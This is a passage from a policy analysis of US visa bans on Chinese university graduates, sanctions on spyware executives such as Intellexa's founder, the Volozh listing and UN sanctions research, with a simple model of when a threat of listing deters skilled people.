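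The researchers had low confidence in the estimate. Four of the 11 universities reported how many graduates went abroad but not how many went to the United States. For those four, the researchers assumed that 32% of the graduates who went abroad went to the United States, the average at the other seven. Nearly half of the 2,847 students come from this step. The share at the seven ranged from 19% to 47%, and using those two values instead gives totals of about 2,300 and 3,500. The university reports also cover every subject, while the 19,000 figure covers only STEM, so the percentages may be too high.

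The top of the range is closer to a judgement than a measurement, since nobody has data on the extra students. It matches what unnamed officials told The New York Times and Reuters in 2020. But the result depends heavily on the choice of 11 universities. The researchers note that the number would be much larger if officials also counted Tsinghua or Peking University.

### What the official figures show

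The government began by cancelling visas that it had already issued. Four months after the proclamation, the State Department had revoked more than 1,000.

Refusals of new applications are counted separately. The State Department's *Immigrant and Nonimmigrant Visa Ineligibilities* table for fiscal 2020, which ended that September, lists the ban on its own line. For 2021, The PIE News, a trade publication on international education, repeats department figures that Forbes had obtained. The department's tables for 2022, 2023 and 2024 no longer have a separate line for the ban, and presumably include these refusals in a general total for entry bans by proclamation.

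| Fiscal year | Temporary visas refused | Refusals overcome | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 107 | 3 | This ban only, from June |
| 2021 | 1,964 | 47 | This ban only |
| 2022 | 1,764 | 123 | Entry bans by proclamation in general |
| 2023 | 1,209 | 75 | Entry bans by proclamation in general |
| 2024 | 1,102 | 48 | Entry bans by proclamation in general |

The 2020 figure is low mainly because the pandemic had closed most visa services. The 2021 figure may be unusually high for the same reason. According to Boston University, the consulates in China resumed student visas in May 2021 after 16 months, so officers were dealing with both new students and those who had put off their studies. The figures for the next three years can only be upper limits on refusals under this ban.

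Every figure in the table is below the CSET minimum of 2,850, but this does not show that the estimate was wrong. Zwetsloot and colleagues also counted students whom the ban deterred from applying, and expected them to make up many of the blocked students, perhaps most. CNN's *A Trump-era policy that shut out top Chinese students* describes a student named Hu, who would not appear in any refusal figure if he never applied. He had delayed his studies by a year because of the pandemic, and feared that if he applied for a new visa, officers would ask about his university record and reject him.

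If the ban blocked 4,000 students in 2021, about half were refused visas and the rest were deterred. But if few were deterred, the ban blocked far fewer students than CSET thought. The refusal figures fit both possibilities. They also include visiting researchers on J visas, whom CSET left out for lack of data, so fewer than 1,964 students were refused.

American officials have described the ban's effect as much smaller than CSET did. A spokesperson told CNN in 2021 that it affected less than 2% of Chinese student visa applicants. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, heard in a briefing that it affected less than 1% of graduate applicants. Much of the difference comes from the comparison group. CSET's 3,000 to 5,000 students are about 1% of all Chinese students in the United States, but 9% to 15% of new Chinese graduate students and a higher share in STEM. The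 STEM comparison is the most useful for judging the effect on AI research, because the ban does not apply to undergraduates and probably affects few people in the humanities. The 1,964 refusals in 2021 equal about a tenth of the new Chinese STEM graduate students in a normal year.

No published study appears to isolate the ban's effect from everything else that happened after 2020. The closest evidence covers the years before it. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) compared the careers and publications of ethnically Chinese researchers with those of others. It found that between 2016 and 2019 ethnically Chinese graduate students became 15% less likely to attend an American doctoral programme. It attributes the changes partly to a sense of hostility, since formal policies could not fully explain them. Because Chinese students were already turning away before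 the ban, simply comparing numbers before and after 2020 would exaggerate its effect.

Researchers could address this problem by using the university employment reports to compare the 11 universities with similar Chinese universities that were not on the Entity List. They could check whether the share of graduates going to the United States fell further at the 11. The pandemic and the general hostility would have affected both groups. The reports might also show how many graduates went to other countries or stayed in China, which the refusal figures do not.

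### Why a former university is a poor filter

A rule like this blocks some people who pose no risk and admits some who do. A calculation with invented numbers shows how large both errors can be. Suppose that 4,000 of 19,000 new Chinese STEM students come from the suspect universities, that 100 of the 19,000 would pass sensitive technology to the Chinese army, and that students from the suspect universities are four times as likely to do so as the others. The ban would stop about 52 of the 100 and admit the other 48. It would also block more than 3,900 students who would not have passed on sensitive technology.

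If students from the suspect universities were 20 times as likely as other students to pass on technology, the ban would stop about 84 of the 100, but it would still block more than 3,900 harmless students. How well the ban works as a filter therefore depends heavily on how much riskier these students are. Neither the proclamation nor the accompanying White House fact sheet gives evidence on this.

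The real results could be worse than in the example, because the Chinese government can adapt. If it wants someone to bring back a particular technique, it can pick a graduate of a university that is not under suspicion. Zwetsloot and colleagues point out that some laboratories at other Chinese universities also do military work. The ban also doesn't seem to cover people who come on other visas. An engineer joining an American AI company on an H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers, could have the same Harbin degree as a student whom officers turned away.

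Officials keep the lists of universities and fields secret, partly to make such evasion harder. But the main targets were easy to guess. According to CSET, Chinese websites quickly identified 13 likely universities from the Commerce Department's public lists. After visa offices reopened in 2021, students compared their refusals in WeChat groups, according to China Daily's *Students hit out at US visa refusals*. A foreign intelligence service could presumably do the same, so the secrecy may be a greater obstacle to ordinary applicants, who cannot find out whether a particular degree or job will count.

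Some reported cases involve very weak ties. According to China Daily, one student lost a visa for having attended a high school affiliated with Northwestern Polytechnical University, one of the Seven Sons. Another had mentioned a short exchange programme at Harbin Institute of Technology in a visa application, believing that only full enrolment would matter. China Daily is a state newspaper and has an interest in choosing the most unfair examples, but the ban's wording is broad enough to allow such decisions. Even full enrolment may reveal little about a person's intentions. The Seven Sons are elite universities, and Zwetsloot and colleagues say nobody knows how much students consider military ties when they choose these universities.

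The PIE News describes a doctoral student working on AI in transport who had been in the United States since 2018. In her fifth year, she went to China to see her family, and officials refused her a visa to return, citing the proclamation. She had to continue remotely and could not complete her doctorate.

The refusal came very late if it was meant to stop her from learning sensitive techniques, because she had already spent years at an American university. She could also continue some of the work from China. A supporter of the ban might answer that her most advanced research was still to come, or that officers knew something about her that the press did not. The published account doesn't say which organisation in her past led to the refusal. But the case shows that the ban can punish people for travelling, since she would not have needed a new visa then if she had stayed in the United States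 instead of visiting her family.

People with valid visas can still be refused entry when they return to the United States. Boston University warned in August 2024 that border officers had questioned some students about matters the proclamation covers, refused them entry and revoked their visas. The students thought the officers had relied on their earlier studies and project work in China, which officers could find on a CV or a laptop.

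### The security case and the universities' objections

The White House fact sheet accused the Chinese army of using some students and researchers to steal American technology, and described military-civil fusion as relying on "co-option and coercion". In the government's view, a student's good intentions are not enough, because the Chinese authorities can pressure the student later. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party adds that the strategy explicitly calls for using academic exchanges to improve China's military. It traces the approach to a 1950 agreement under which China sent tens of thousands of students, scientists and technicians to the Soviet Union.

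There is also a practical argument for looking at affiliations. Officers can check a university's ties to the arms industry, but a 23-year-old applicant rarely has a record that would reveal a plan for espionage, sabotage or technology transfer. Officers could already refuse individuals on those grounds, and they used that power 586 times for temporary visas in fiscal 2020, counting all nationalities. But the State Department had argued in 2018 that its existing powers were inadequate for Chinese students it considered a risk. Many graduates of the Seven Sons also go on to work for state defence companies or the military, so a student could strengthen those organisations without stealing anything.

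These arguments make a good case for closer screening of some applicants, but a weaker one for refusing nearly everyone from a university. The fact sheet promised that the ban would not affect students who came "for legitimate reasons", but the proclamation contains no general exemption for them, so they have to qualify for a specific one, such as the national interest exemption. The Biden administration allowed waivers of this kind, according to The PIE News, but officers recorded only 47 refusals as overcome in 2021.

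The universities had different objections. Thomas reports that the Association of American Universities issued a statement the day before the proclamation opposing "blanket restrictions" on Chinese students. Some senators were then proposing a much broader ban, which would have barred most Chinese nationals from graduate study in any STEM field. The American Council on Education accepted that the proclamation affected few students. Its main complaint, as its assistant vice president Sarah Spreitzer told The PIE News, was that the State Department would not share its lists of fields and organisations. Boston University went further and said it was working through professional associations to reverse the policy.

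Think tank researchers object more broadly that the United States loses talent it would otherwise have gained. The Carnegie Endowment argues that overly broad restrictions affect highly skilled graduates, many of whom would have stayed and contributed to American science. The Quincy Institute (2026) finds that the United States has been unusually good at attracting and keeping talented Chinese researchers.

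This is important for AI, where a few people can make a large difference. But it is a weaker objection to this ban, because graduates of the 11 universities might be less likely to stay than other Chinese students. Weighing the two sides would require knowing how many of the blocked students would have settled in the United States and how many would have taken sensitive knowledge home, and the refusal figures don't measure either.

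### The changes of 2025 and 2026

The proclamation has no end date, and neither Biden nor Trump has ended it. In Trump's second term, the government added restrictions. On May 27, 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told consulates to stop scheduling student visa interviews, according to The Conference Board's *US Department of Education Increases Scrutiny of International Student Visas*. The next day he said the State Department would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with links to the Communist Party or studying in "critical fields".

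Rubio's announcement went beyond the 2020 ban, Proclamation 10043, which requires a student to have a tie to a suspect organisation as well as a relevant field. The field alone might now be enough, which would expose anyone from China studying machine learning. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, called the term "critical fields" intentionally ambiguous. One White House list has 18 critical technology areas, including AI, while the older list that visa officers use has 15 categories and includes some kinds of urban planning. If officials looked only at plausible military uses such as missile design and cryptography, the centre expected the policy to affect between several hundred and 2,000 Chinese graduate students.

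Revoking a visa can also be harsher than refusing one, because it can affect people who already live in the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Visa Issuances, Refusals, and Revocations* says the government may be able to deport someone in the country whose temporary visa it has revoked. Gan, Xiong and colleagues, in *Dreams cut short, Chinese students anxious and angry*, interviewed a first-year doctoral student in computer science who lost his visa at the border around the time of Rubio's announcement, while returning from presenting his research at a conference in Asia and visiting home. He said officers held him for 48 hours and took his phone and laptop.

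It is unclear how far the government carried out the threat. According to the law firm Steptoe, interviews resumed with stricter checks, including checks on applicants' attitudes to the United States. Steptoe also reported in 2025 that the government had revoked more than 6,000 student visas that year, citing overstays and breaches of the law. The Congressional Research Service puts revocations of all types of visa at over 100,000. Neither figure separates out Chinese students, let alone those in critical fields.

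Caixin (2025) reported that the Department of Homeland Security also proposed limiting students' stays to four years. Students can currently remain until their course ends. An American doctorate often takes five or six years, so many doctoral students would have to ask for more time before finishing.

New student visas for Chinese applicants fell by more than a third in the summer of 2025, according to Caixin's *U.S. Student Visas for Chinese and Indian Nationals Plummet Under Trump* (2026). The State Department issued 46% fewer F-1 visas, the main type of student visa, to Chinese applicants in May to August 2025 than in the same months of 2017, according to the Center for Immigration Studies, a think tank cited in the Washington Examiner's *Dramatic decline in visas issued to Chinese and Indian students under Trump* (2026).

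These falls are much larger than the 2020 ban alone could have caused, but their causes are hard to identify. Aw, who heads the international educators' association NAFSA, called the drop in student visas that summer a direct result of policy. Cecilia Esterline of the Niskanen Center told the Daily Herald that nobody could separate the effects of policy and lower demand on the wider fall in visas that year. The interview pause came at the busiest time of year and affected students from every country. Indian students, who face no military-civil fusion ban, received 60% fewer visas than in the same months of 2017, a steeper fall than for Chinese students.

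## When does the threat of listing deter a skilled person?

The threat of listing is most likely to deter someone who has property or career plans abroad and can stay off the list by refusing the forbidden work. Once listed, that person has a reason to change only if there is a realistic chance of removal. Sanctions and visa bans over spyware are the best test so far. American visa bans frightened many employees of Israeli spyware companies, but Intellexa kept selling its Predator spyware after the United States listed its founder.

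### A simple model

Suppose someone receives an offer of work that could put them on a sanctions list. In a simple model, the person refuses when

p × (F − C) > G

Here p is the chance that a government lists the person for accepting the work. F is the value of what the listing would take away, such as foreign property, travel and jobs. C is the compensation that the employer or the person's own government would provide, and G is what the person gains from the work. The left side is the expected loss from accepting.

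The people and numbers in this table are invented. Each person has an offer to help develop an AI chip from stolen American designs.

| | Executive with property abroad | Researcher hoping to emigrate | Engineer settled at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from a listing (F) | $10 million | $2 million | $50,000 |
| Compensation (C) | $2 million | $200,000 | $40,000 |
| Gain from the work (G) | $500,000 | $90,000 | $20,000 |
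| Chance of listing above which the person refuses | 6.25% | 5% | None |

If the chance of a listing is 10%, the executive refuses the work because the expected loss is $800,000. The researcher also refuses, since the expected loss of $180,000 is twice the gain. The engineer has an expected loss of only $1,000 and accepts. Even if a listing were certain, the engineer would still accept, because it would cost $10,000 after compensation and the work pays $20,000.

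If the chance of being listed is only 1%, all three accept. That is roughly the risk that an employee of SPND, Iran's weapons research organisation, faced in the American listings of 2019. At those odds, the researcher would refuse only if more than $9 million were at stake.

Governments can increase F by imposing sanctions together or by extending a visa ban to the person's family. The other side can respond by increasing C. In the example with a 10% risk, the researcher's government could cancel out the threat by promising to pay just over $1.1 million to anyone who is listed, and it would pay only if that happened.

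The model treats people as more calculating and better informed than they are. Nobody knows the real value of p, so people act on rumours and on what has happened to their colleagues. Some of what they care about is also hard to quantify. An engineer who believes in the project may see a listing as an honour, in which case C could be larger than F.

### Before and after the listing

The threat is strongest before the government carries it out. If the researcher accepts and the United States adds them to its list, the $2 million is gone whether or not they leave, so the original threat no longer gives them a reason to leave.

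A route off the list can give a listed person a new reason to leave the project. Suppose removal would restore half the loss, or $1 million, because some missed jobs will not come back. Staying brings the $200,000 in compensation and another $90,000 in pay. Leaving is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of removal by more than 29 percentage points. A researcher who has heard of people waiting ten years for an answer to a removal request will probably stay.

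But a way off the list can also weaken the original threat. If the researcher expects to be free of the sanctions within two years whatever they do, the loss might be only $300,000 instead of $2 million. At a 10% chance of being listed, the expected loss, less the compensation, is $10,000, so they take the job. Removal therefore has to depend on leaving the project, not on waiting. The five-year limit on listings in H.R. 8283, the House bill on copying AI models, would be fairer to people listed by mistake, but it would also reduce the threat without giving anyone a reason to quit.

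Warning people in advance also gives them time to protect their assets. An executive who takes the threat seriously can sell a house abroad and move the money home, then accept the offer with much less to lose. The threat may last longer for people whose main asset is their skill, such as researchers, because they cannot sell a future career abroad.

### When good conduct does not protect a person

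So far the model assumes that a person who refuses the work is safe. If refusing still leaves some chance of a listing, call it q, the person refuses only when

(p − q) × (F − C) > G

Suppose officials use vague criteria and sometimes list people who merely worked near the stolen chip project. The researcher now faces a 10% chance of being listed if they accept and a 6% chance if they refuse. The penalty is unchanged, but accepting adds only four percentage points of risk, an expected loss of $72,000. That is less than the $90,000 they gain by accepting, so the threat no longer deters them.

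Status-based rules can also weaken the threat of listing. The American visa ban on graduates of certain Chinese universities already excludes many of them for good. An engineer with a degree from Harbin Institute of Technology may have no American visa to lose, so the threat of refusing one would not deter them. A status-based rule can still discourage people from acquiring the status if they know about the rule when they choose a university or an employer.

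Some legal grounds are so broad that people can hardly predict what they cover, such as the State Department's power to exclude foreigners whose presence could seriously harm foreign policy. The department used this power in 2024 against people in the spyware trade. In December 2025 it cited the same section of the law against five people it accused of organising efforts to make American platforms suppress opinions, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *State Department imposes visa sanctions for alleged censorship*.

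Vague rules frighten cautious people, who may avoid a whole field to be safe. A government that wants an industry to shrink might welcome this. This effect is less useful in AI if the government wants engineers to turn down one kind of work and carry on with the rest.

### The record of UN sanctions

The Targeted Sanctions Consortium's research on UN targeted sanctions gives some idea of how often this sort of pressure succeeds. The project ran from 2009 to 2016 and involved more than 50 scholars and policy practitioners, according to the Geneva Graduate Institute's *UN Targeted Sanctions Databases*. Biersteker, Eckert and colleagues (2018) present the data in *UN targeted sanctions datasets (1991–2013)*.

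The researchers split each country's sanctions into episodes, because the Security Council often changes the measures and their purpose. *Designing UN Targeted Sanctions*, a paper on the project, describes a database of 56 episodes with more than 280 variables for each. The researchers judged every episode against up to three purposes. Sanctions can coerce a target into changing its behaviour, constrain it by cutting off resources it needs, or signal that it has broken an international norm.

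Biersteker and van Bergeijk's *How and When Do Sanctions Work* reports that the sanctions succeeded in coercing their targets only 10% of the time, and in constraining or signalling 27% of the time. If these rates come from about 56 episodes, the 10% represents five or six successes, so judging a few episodes differently would change it noticeably.

Biersteker and van Bergeijk also argue that threatening sanctions works better than imposing them, because by the time a government imposes them, the target has already decided to take the risk. They cite Yemen's president, Ali Abdullah Saleh, who reportedly decided to step down in 2012 partly because of the threat of sanctions. This supports the model's claim about timing. However, threats may seem more effective partly because the targets who give in to them were probably the easiest to persuade.

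They also report that about 40% of the successes in changing behaviour came in the first year of sanctions, while more than 60% of the failures had lasted over three years. Some of this gap arises because governments tend to lift sanctions that have worked and keep those that have not.

None of these figures measures the effect on individuals. The score for an episode covers a whole programme, in which the Council might freeze the assets of 40 people and ban arms sales while negotiators and peacekeepers are also at work. If a rebel group then signs a peace agreement, we can't tell from the score whether one of its commanders signed because his bank account was frozen. The scores also don't count people who decided not to join the rebels for fear of a travel ban.

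UN sanctions also bind every country, so a person listed only by the United States has more places left to go. But the UN's targets have often been governments and armed groups with causes they would fight for, and according to Biersteker and van Bergeijk, strongly ideological targets are almost impossible to coerce. An engineer weighing two job offers may be much easier to influence.

They observe that some individuals whom the UN listed for financing terrorism felt no shame, because they thought their cause was just, but their neighbours shunned them anyway. A listing can therefore harm a person's standing at home even if they own nothing abroad. This depends on whether the people around them agree with the listing, and colleagues in a state laboratory may not.

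Individual cases come closer to the question, especially when we know roughly what the person had to lose.

### Arkady Volozh and Yandex

Arkady Volozh, a co-founder of the Russian search company Yandex, resembles the executive in the model. RFE/RL's *EU Removes Yandex Co-Founder Volozh From Sanctions List* reports that he said he had lived in Israel since 2014, which means much of his life was outside Russia.

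The European Union listed Yandex co-founder Volozh in June 2022, just over three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Kyiv Independent's *EU removes sanctions against Yandex co-founder Volozh* reports that the EU argued Yandex promoted pro-government narratives. On June 3, Yandex announced that he had resigned as chief executive and left the board.

Arkady Volozh's family trust held 45.3% of the votes in Yandex's parent company but only 8.6% of the economic interest, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Yandex CEO Arkady Volozh resigns after EU sanctions* (2022). Volozh handed his voting power to the board while the sanctions lasted. He called the EU's decision "misguided and ultimately counterproductive".

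Arkady Volozh condemned the war in August 2023, calling it "barbaric". His lawyers asked the EU to lift the sanctions a few days later, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Founder of Russian tech giant Yandex Arkady Volozh seeking EU sanction relief* (2023), which cites the Financial Times. EU countries agreed in February 2024 to remove him from the sanctions list, and the EU published the decision in its Official Journal on March 13. He now runs Nebius, an AI infrastructure company.

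The listing almost certainly caused the resignation, since the two happened at the same time and a listed chief executive would have been a serious problem for a company with European banks and investors. Giving up his votes probably helped too, since it made it harder to argue that he still controlled Yandex.

His reason for speaking out is less clear. He had said nothing in public against the war for almost 18 months, and he was under sanctions for more than a year of that time. The timing of the request suggests that he hoped the statement would help his case. But he may have opposed the war from the start and kept quiet to protect colleagues in Russia. In that case, the listing could have affected the timing of his statement but not his views.

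Reuters' *Yandex cofounder Arkady Volozh to be removed from EU Russian sanctions list* (2024) reported that Volozh was also on course to cut his ties with Yandex's Russian business, which a group of investors had agreed to buy. The war might well have forced that sale without any listing, because a technology company with foreign shareholders could hardly have gone on as before while running Russia's main search engine. Comparing him with Russian technology executives who lived abroad but were never listed would help separate the effect of the listing from that of the war.

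The threat of listing did not deter Volozh, who kept his post after the invasion even though other Russian businessmen were being sanctioned. He left once the EU had listed him. His later behaviour fits the second part of the model better, since he had much to regain and took steps that made his removal from the list more likely.

Volozh's case could have encouraged others to oppose the war. A source close to him told the Financial Times in 2023 that hundreds of listed Russian businessmen were watching it. At the time, the newspaper knew of only one person, the banker Oleg Tinkov, who had got sanctions lifted by opposing the war.

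But the EU's published decision gives no reasons for removing Volozh, according to Interfax's *EU removes former Yandex CEO Volozh from sanctions list*. It also removed a former vice-president of a Russian conglomerate and the head of the European branch of a Russian motorcycle club. Another businessman could not tell from the decision whether he had to condemn the war, sell his company or do both.

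### Visa bans on spyware workers

Spyware makers are a closer match for AI companies. Their most valuable employees are a few experts who find weaknesses in phones and computers, and many of them could work anywhere. In February 2024 the State Department announced that it would refuse visas to people involved in the misuse of commercial spyware. According to TechTarget, the policy also covers people who profit from the misuse, and spouses and children.

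The ban can apply to people whose nationality normally lets them enter the United States without a visa. PBS's *U.S. rolls out visa restriction policy on people who misuse spyware* reported that the department was not expected to name anyone, because American law keeps visa records confidential. The threat therefore spread mostly by word of mouth.

The first use of the policy affected 13 people. Israel Hayom's *How the US led to Israel's offensive cyber collapse* (2025) describes a much wider round in September 2024, when the American embassy told employees of Israeli companies, including junior staff, to hand in their passports so that it could remove their visas. The article refers to "hundreds" of people in one passage and "dozens" in another, so the scale is uncertain.

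One senior executive, whom the newspaper calls Meir, received letters cancelling his visa and those of his wife and children. His son had planned to spend a semester at an American university, and his wife worked for an American company. Meir said that losing an American visa was grounds for dismissal anywhere in the technology industry. In the model's terms, F was large for Meir, and cancelling his family's visas made it larger.

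One worker in the industry described "hysteria" among staff who had not yet received a letter. Some had reacted earlier. After the Commerce Department put the spyware companies NSO and Candiru on the Entity List in November 2021, employees resigned and omitted the companies from their CVs. The listing did not restrict them personally, but they feared that visa bans and asset freezes would follow. As deterrence theory predicts, they acted on the threat before anyone carried it out.

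NSO also lost its incoming chief executive, Isaac Benbenisti, who had joined in August 2021 and was due to take over from the co-founder Shalev Hulio. He resigned within days of the listing, citing the special circumstances, and Hulio stayed in charge, according to Tech Newsday's *CEO-Designate of NSO Spyware Firm Resigns After Blacklist* (2021). Benbenisti had less invested in the company than Hulio, and presumably more to gain from leaving.

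However, people who leave a company may continue the same work elsewhere. Israel Hayom's *'Don't even try to come'* (2025) reported that dozens of workers, including experts in finding software weaknesses, had decided to move abroad and work for foreign companies. Industry sources named Barcelona, Singapore, Cyprus, Malta and Dubai as destinations, and said the emigrants were developing similar products there without Israeli export controls. If so, the threat moved these people abroad without much changing the work they did.

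The newspaper's sources were mostly industry insiders who wanted the Israeli government's help, so they had a reason to exaggerate. Some also blamed the policy on anti-Israeli feeling in Washington but offered little evidence. The number of Israeli companies in the field reportedly fell from 18 in 2021 to six in 2023, before the visa policy existed. Israel itself had cut the companies' permitted export markets from about 100 countries to 37. Many of the emigrants may simply have needed a new job.

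The visa bans also seem to have applied to people because of where they worked, whatever they had done. A junior programmer could not stop a foreign police force from spying on journalists, but could resign. The policy therefore gave employees a reason to leave the company, but those who stayed had no reason to insist on more careful sales, because their visas did not depend on it.

### Intellexa after its founder's listing

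On March 5, 2024, the United States went further and froze the assets of individual spyware executives. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Members of the Intellexa Commercial Spyware Consortium* (2024) names Tal Dilian, a former Israeli intelligence officer who founded Intellexa, and Sara Hamou, who managed parts of its network of companies. It also names five of those companies. Their main product, Predator, can read a phone's messages and turn on its microphone.

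An expert in the Israeli spyware industry told Haaretz that the message of the sanctions was that Washington "will reach you" even in Europe or the Persian Gulf, according to Reader Supported News' *US Sanctions Former Israeli Intel Officer Behind Spyware Firms*. Moving to Cyprus or Dubai would no longer keep anyone safe. ICIJ's *Notorious Predator spyware firm Intellexa hit with new US sanctions* identifies five more people whom the Treasury sanctioned in September.

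| Person | Listed | Alleged role | Later events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tal Dilian | March 2024 | Founder | Convicted in Athens, February 2026 |
| Sara Hamou | March 2024 | Manager and specialist in offshore companies | Removed from the list, December 2025; convicted in Athens, February 2026 |
| Felix Bitzios | September 2024 | Senior official | Convicted in Athens, February 2026 |
| Andrea Gambazzi | September 2024 | Owner of a company that handled payments | Removed from the list, December 2025 |
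| Merom Harpaz | September 2024 | Top executive | Removed from the list, December 2025 |
| Panagiota Karaoli | September 2024 | Senior official | Not among those removed in December 2025 |
| Artemis Artemiou | September 2024 | Senior official | Not among those removed in December 2025 |

After the March listings, Intellexa's remaining managers knew that the Treasury was willing to list individuals at their company, which should have been a strong warning. American officials said in September that the company had nevertheless continued to sell spyware. The five new targets may not all have been involved in those sales.

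The security company Recorded Future, which tracks the servers that Predator's customers use, saw a significant drop in use of the spyware after the March sanctions and the company's own reports on it. By late August 2024, Recorded Future (2024) had found at least four active groups of servers, one of them probably linked to the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

The Congolese operation seems to have stopped about two weeks after that report came out, according to Recorded Future's *Predator Still Active, with New Client and Corporate Links Identified*. The Treasury's second round of listings came in the same month, so either the publicity or the sanctions could have been responsible. A suspected operation in Angola became inactive around the same time but resumed in early 2025. A new customer in Mozambique had become active in the first half of 2024, just as the United States was acting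 against the founder.

Recorded Future concluded that Intellexa had fewer customers than before and that sanctions and exposure had probably raised its costs. Operators of its Predator spyware had also become better at hiding, adding another layer of servers between themselves and their targets and relying less on web addresses that imitated local news sites. Some of the apparent decline may therefore reflect activity that researchers could no longer see.

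In *Intellexa's Global Corporate Web*, Vögele (2025) found that the group was still active in December 2025 and had probably used a company in a Czech network to ship products to its customers. Vögele also traced four people who appeared to be employees. One of them, a software developer in Skopje, had worked for a company tied to Predator's original developer and later moved to another European cybersecurity company. None of the four is among the seven people listed above, and staff like these could apparently still get ordinary jobs.

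Dilian eventually faced prison, a worse threat than a freeze. On February 26, 2026, an Athens court convicted him, Hamou, Bitzios and a Greek businessman over the use of Predator in Greece. The court sentenced each of them to 126 years and eight months but suspended the sentences pending appeal, according to Amnesty International's *Convictions in ‘Predatorgate’ scandal offer rare accountability in abuse of surveillance technology* (2026). *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware* (Rijtano, 2026) reports that in practice they face up to eight years in prison.

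### Why three people came off the list

When the Treasury listed Dilian and Hamou, it said the goal of sanctions was "not to punish, but to bring about a positive change in behavior". In December 2025 it removed Hamou after 21 months on the list, and Gambazzi and Harpaz after 15. By comparison, Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, a middleman in Pakistan's nuclear smuggling network, spent nearly 11 years under American sanctions.

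An unnamed US official said the three had asked the government to reconsider and had "demonstrated measures to separate themselves" from Intellexa, according to StratNews Global. If that is right, the listings led these three people to separate from Intellexa when the threat of listing had not. Gambazzi and Harpaz were apparently still with Intellexa when the Treasury listed Hamou in March 2024, and they left after it listed them too. Biersteker and van Bergeijk would expect the reverse, but the case fits the model if the two men had thought a listing was unlikely and then believed they could get off the list.

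Other explanations are possible. Greek prosecutors were pursuing a case against people at Intellexa, which was a good reason to leave, and the company was losing customers. The US government has also published no evidence that the three left. According to The Record's *Treasury removes sanctions for three executives tied to spyware maker Intellexa*, it was unclear whether Gambazzi and Harpaz still held their old roles.

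Natalia Krapiva, a lawyer at the digital rights group Access Now, said the public deserved to see proof that the people removed from the sanctions list had cut their ties with Intellexa. She warned that hasty removals could suggest to others that targeting Americans has few consequences. Hamou was convicted about eight weeks after her removal. The conviction concerned past conduct, so it doesn't show that she still had ties to Intellexa, but the timing made the decision to remove her look worse.

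Secrecy also makes a removal much less effective as an incentive. Karaoli or Artemiou would need to know what Harpaz did to satisfy the Treasury. Resigning might have been enough, or he might have had to sell shares or hand over information. A listed AI engineer would have the same problem and might decide that hiring good lawyers matters more than changing their conduct. The Treasury could publish its reasons for a removal, as it normally does for a listing, so that the next person deciding whether to quit would know what to do.

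People on UN lists have even less reason to expect that quitting will get them removed, because one government's objection can block a removal. Biersteker and van den Herik (2026) write that most people and organisations under UN sanctions are listed for reasons other than terrorism and have lacked the due process protections available to terrorism suspects.

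## Does closing foreign careers push researchers into state projects?

Losing a career abroad helped push at least one important scientist, the rocket engineer Qian Xuesen, into a state weapons programme. But most researchers whose later moves are known went elsewhere. Chinese students who turned away from American doctorates after 2016 mostly chose other English-speaking countries, and few leading Chinese AI researchers in the United States have returned to China. There is hardly any direct evidence about people blocked by a ban.

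### What the claim says

A skilled researcher can usually choose between working abroad, working for a private employer at home and working for the state. A visa ban removes some or all of the foreign jobs. A sanctions listing can also deter private employers at home that have foreign customers or investors, but it doesn't deter the state. According to the displacement claim, some restricted researchers therefore take state work that they would not otherwise have taken.

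A ban can push only some researchers into state projects. A researcher whose second choice was a private company will go there when foreign jobs are closed to them, unless the company is afraid to hire them. Someone who always wanted to build missiles for their country would not have gone abroad anyway, so a ban doesn't affect their choice of work.

The numbers in this table are invented. They show where 100 graduates of one Chinese university might go.

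| | No restriction | US visa ban | US visa ban and wary private employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Other countries | 10 | 28 | 28 |
| Private work at home | 30 | 42 | 32 |
| State work | 20 | 30 | 40 |

After the visa ban, 30 graduates are in state work, but 20 of them would have been there anyway. The ban pushed the other ten into state work, a quarter of the people it kept out of the United States. If private employers also become wary, the number pushed into state work doubles to 20. Counting everyone in a state job would exaggerate the effect in both cases.

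Measuring displacement requires knowing what people would have done without the restriction. The best test would compare students who were admitted to American universities but refused visas with similar admitted students who received them, since everyone in both groups had wanted to leave. If 30% of the refused students were in state laboratories five years later, and 10% of those who received visas had returned to such work, displacement would explain most of the difference. The American ban on graduates of certain Chinese universities created a suitable group of refused students, but no published study seems to have followed them.

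The answer also depends on what counts as state work. Most Chinese universities are public, so a computer vision professor who returns from California joins the state's payroll but may do the same research as before. Pushing researchers out of foreign careers is a security concern mainly when they move into defence companies, weapons laboratories or state AI institutes.

### Where Chinese students went after 2016

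The best data on how Chinese researchers respond to a hostile climate come from Flynn and colleagues, who found that ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to enter American doctoral programmes. They used public CVs from ORCID, a website where academics record their education and jobs, for 129,223 people who began doctorates in science, engineering or medicine in any country between 2008 and 2019. An algorithm inferred from each person's name whether they were ethnically Chinese.

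The study uses difference-in-differences. It takes the change after 2016 in the share of ethnically Chinese students choosing the United States and subtracts the change among other students. This removes trends that affected all students, such as higher fees. The share fell by 3.5 percentage points relative to other students. The 15% figure is this fall divided by 24%, the share of the whole sample who enrolled in the United States. Flynn and colleagues estimate that at least 5,760 Chinese students stayed away from American doctoral programmes between 2016 and 2019 because of the tensions.

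Most of the missing students seem to have gone to other English-speaking countries, where enrolment rose by 2.2 percentage points, almost two thirds of the American loss. The researchers found no increase in enrolment at Chinese universities. This is evidence against a strong version of the displacement claim, because these students had another option abroad and chose it.

The fall was steeper among students from the best universities, at 5.7 points. Foreign laboratories most want these students, who also have the most offers from elsewhere.

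The study also covers 50,890 people who had graduated from an American university. After 2016, ethnically Chinese graduates became 3.6 percentage points, or about 4%, less likely to take their first job in the United States. Other English-speaking countries gained 0.85 points, about a quarter of the loss. Some of the rest presumably went to China, so displacement may be more common among graduates looking for work than among students looking for a place to study. The main results do not show who employed these graduates.

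These data could easily miss the people most relevant to this question. Everyone in the student sample started a doctorate somewhere, so it would exclude a graduate who gave up on studying in California and took a job at a missile company. ORCID users also publish more than other researchers, and the ORCID data may miss engineers in secret laboratories, who have little reason to keep a public CV.

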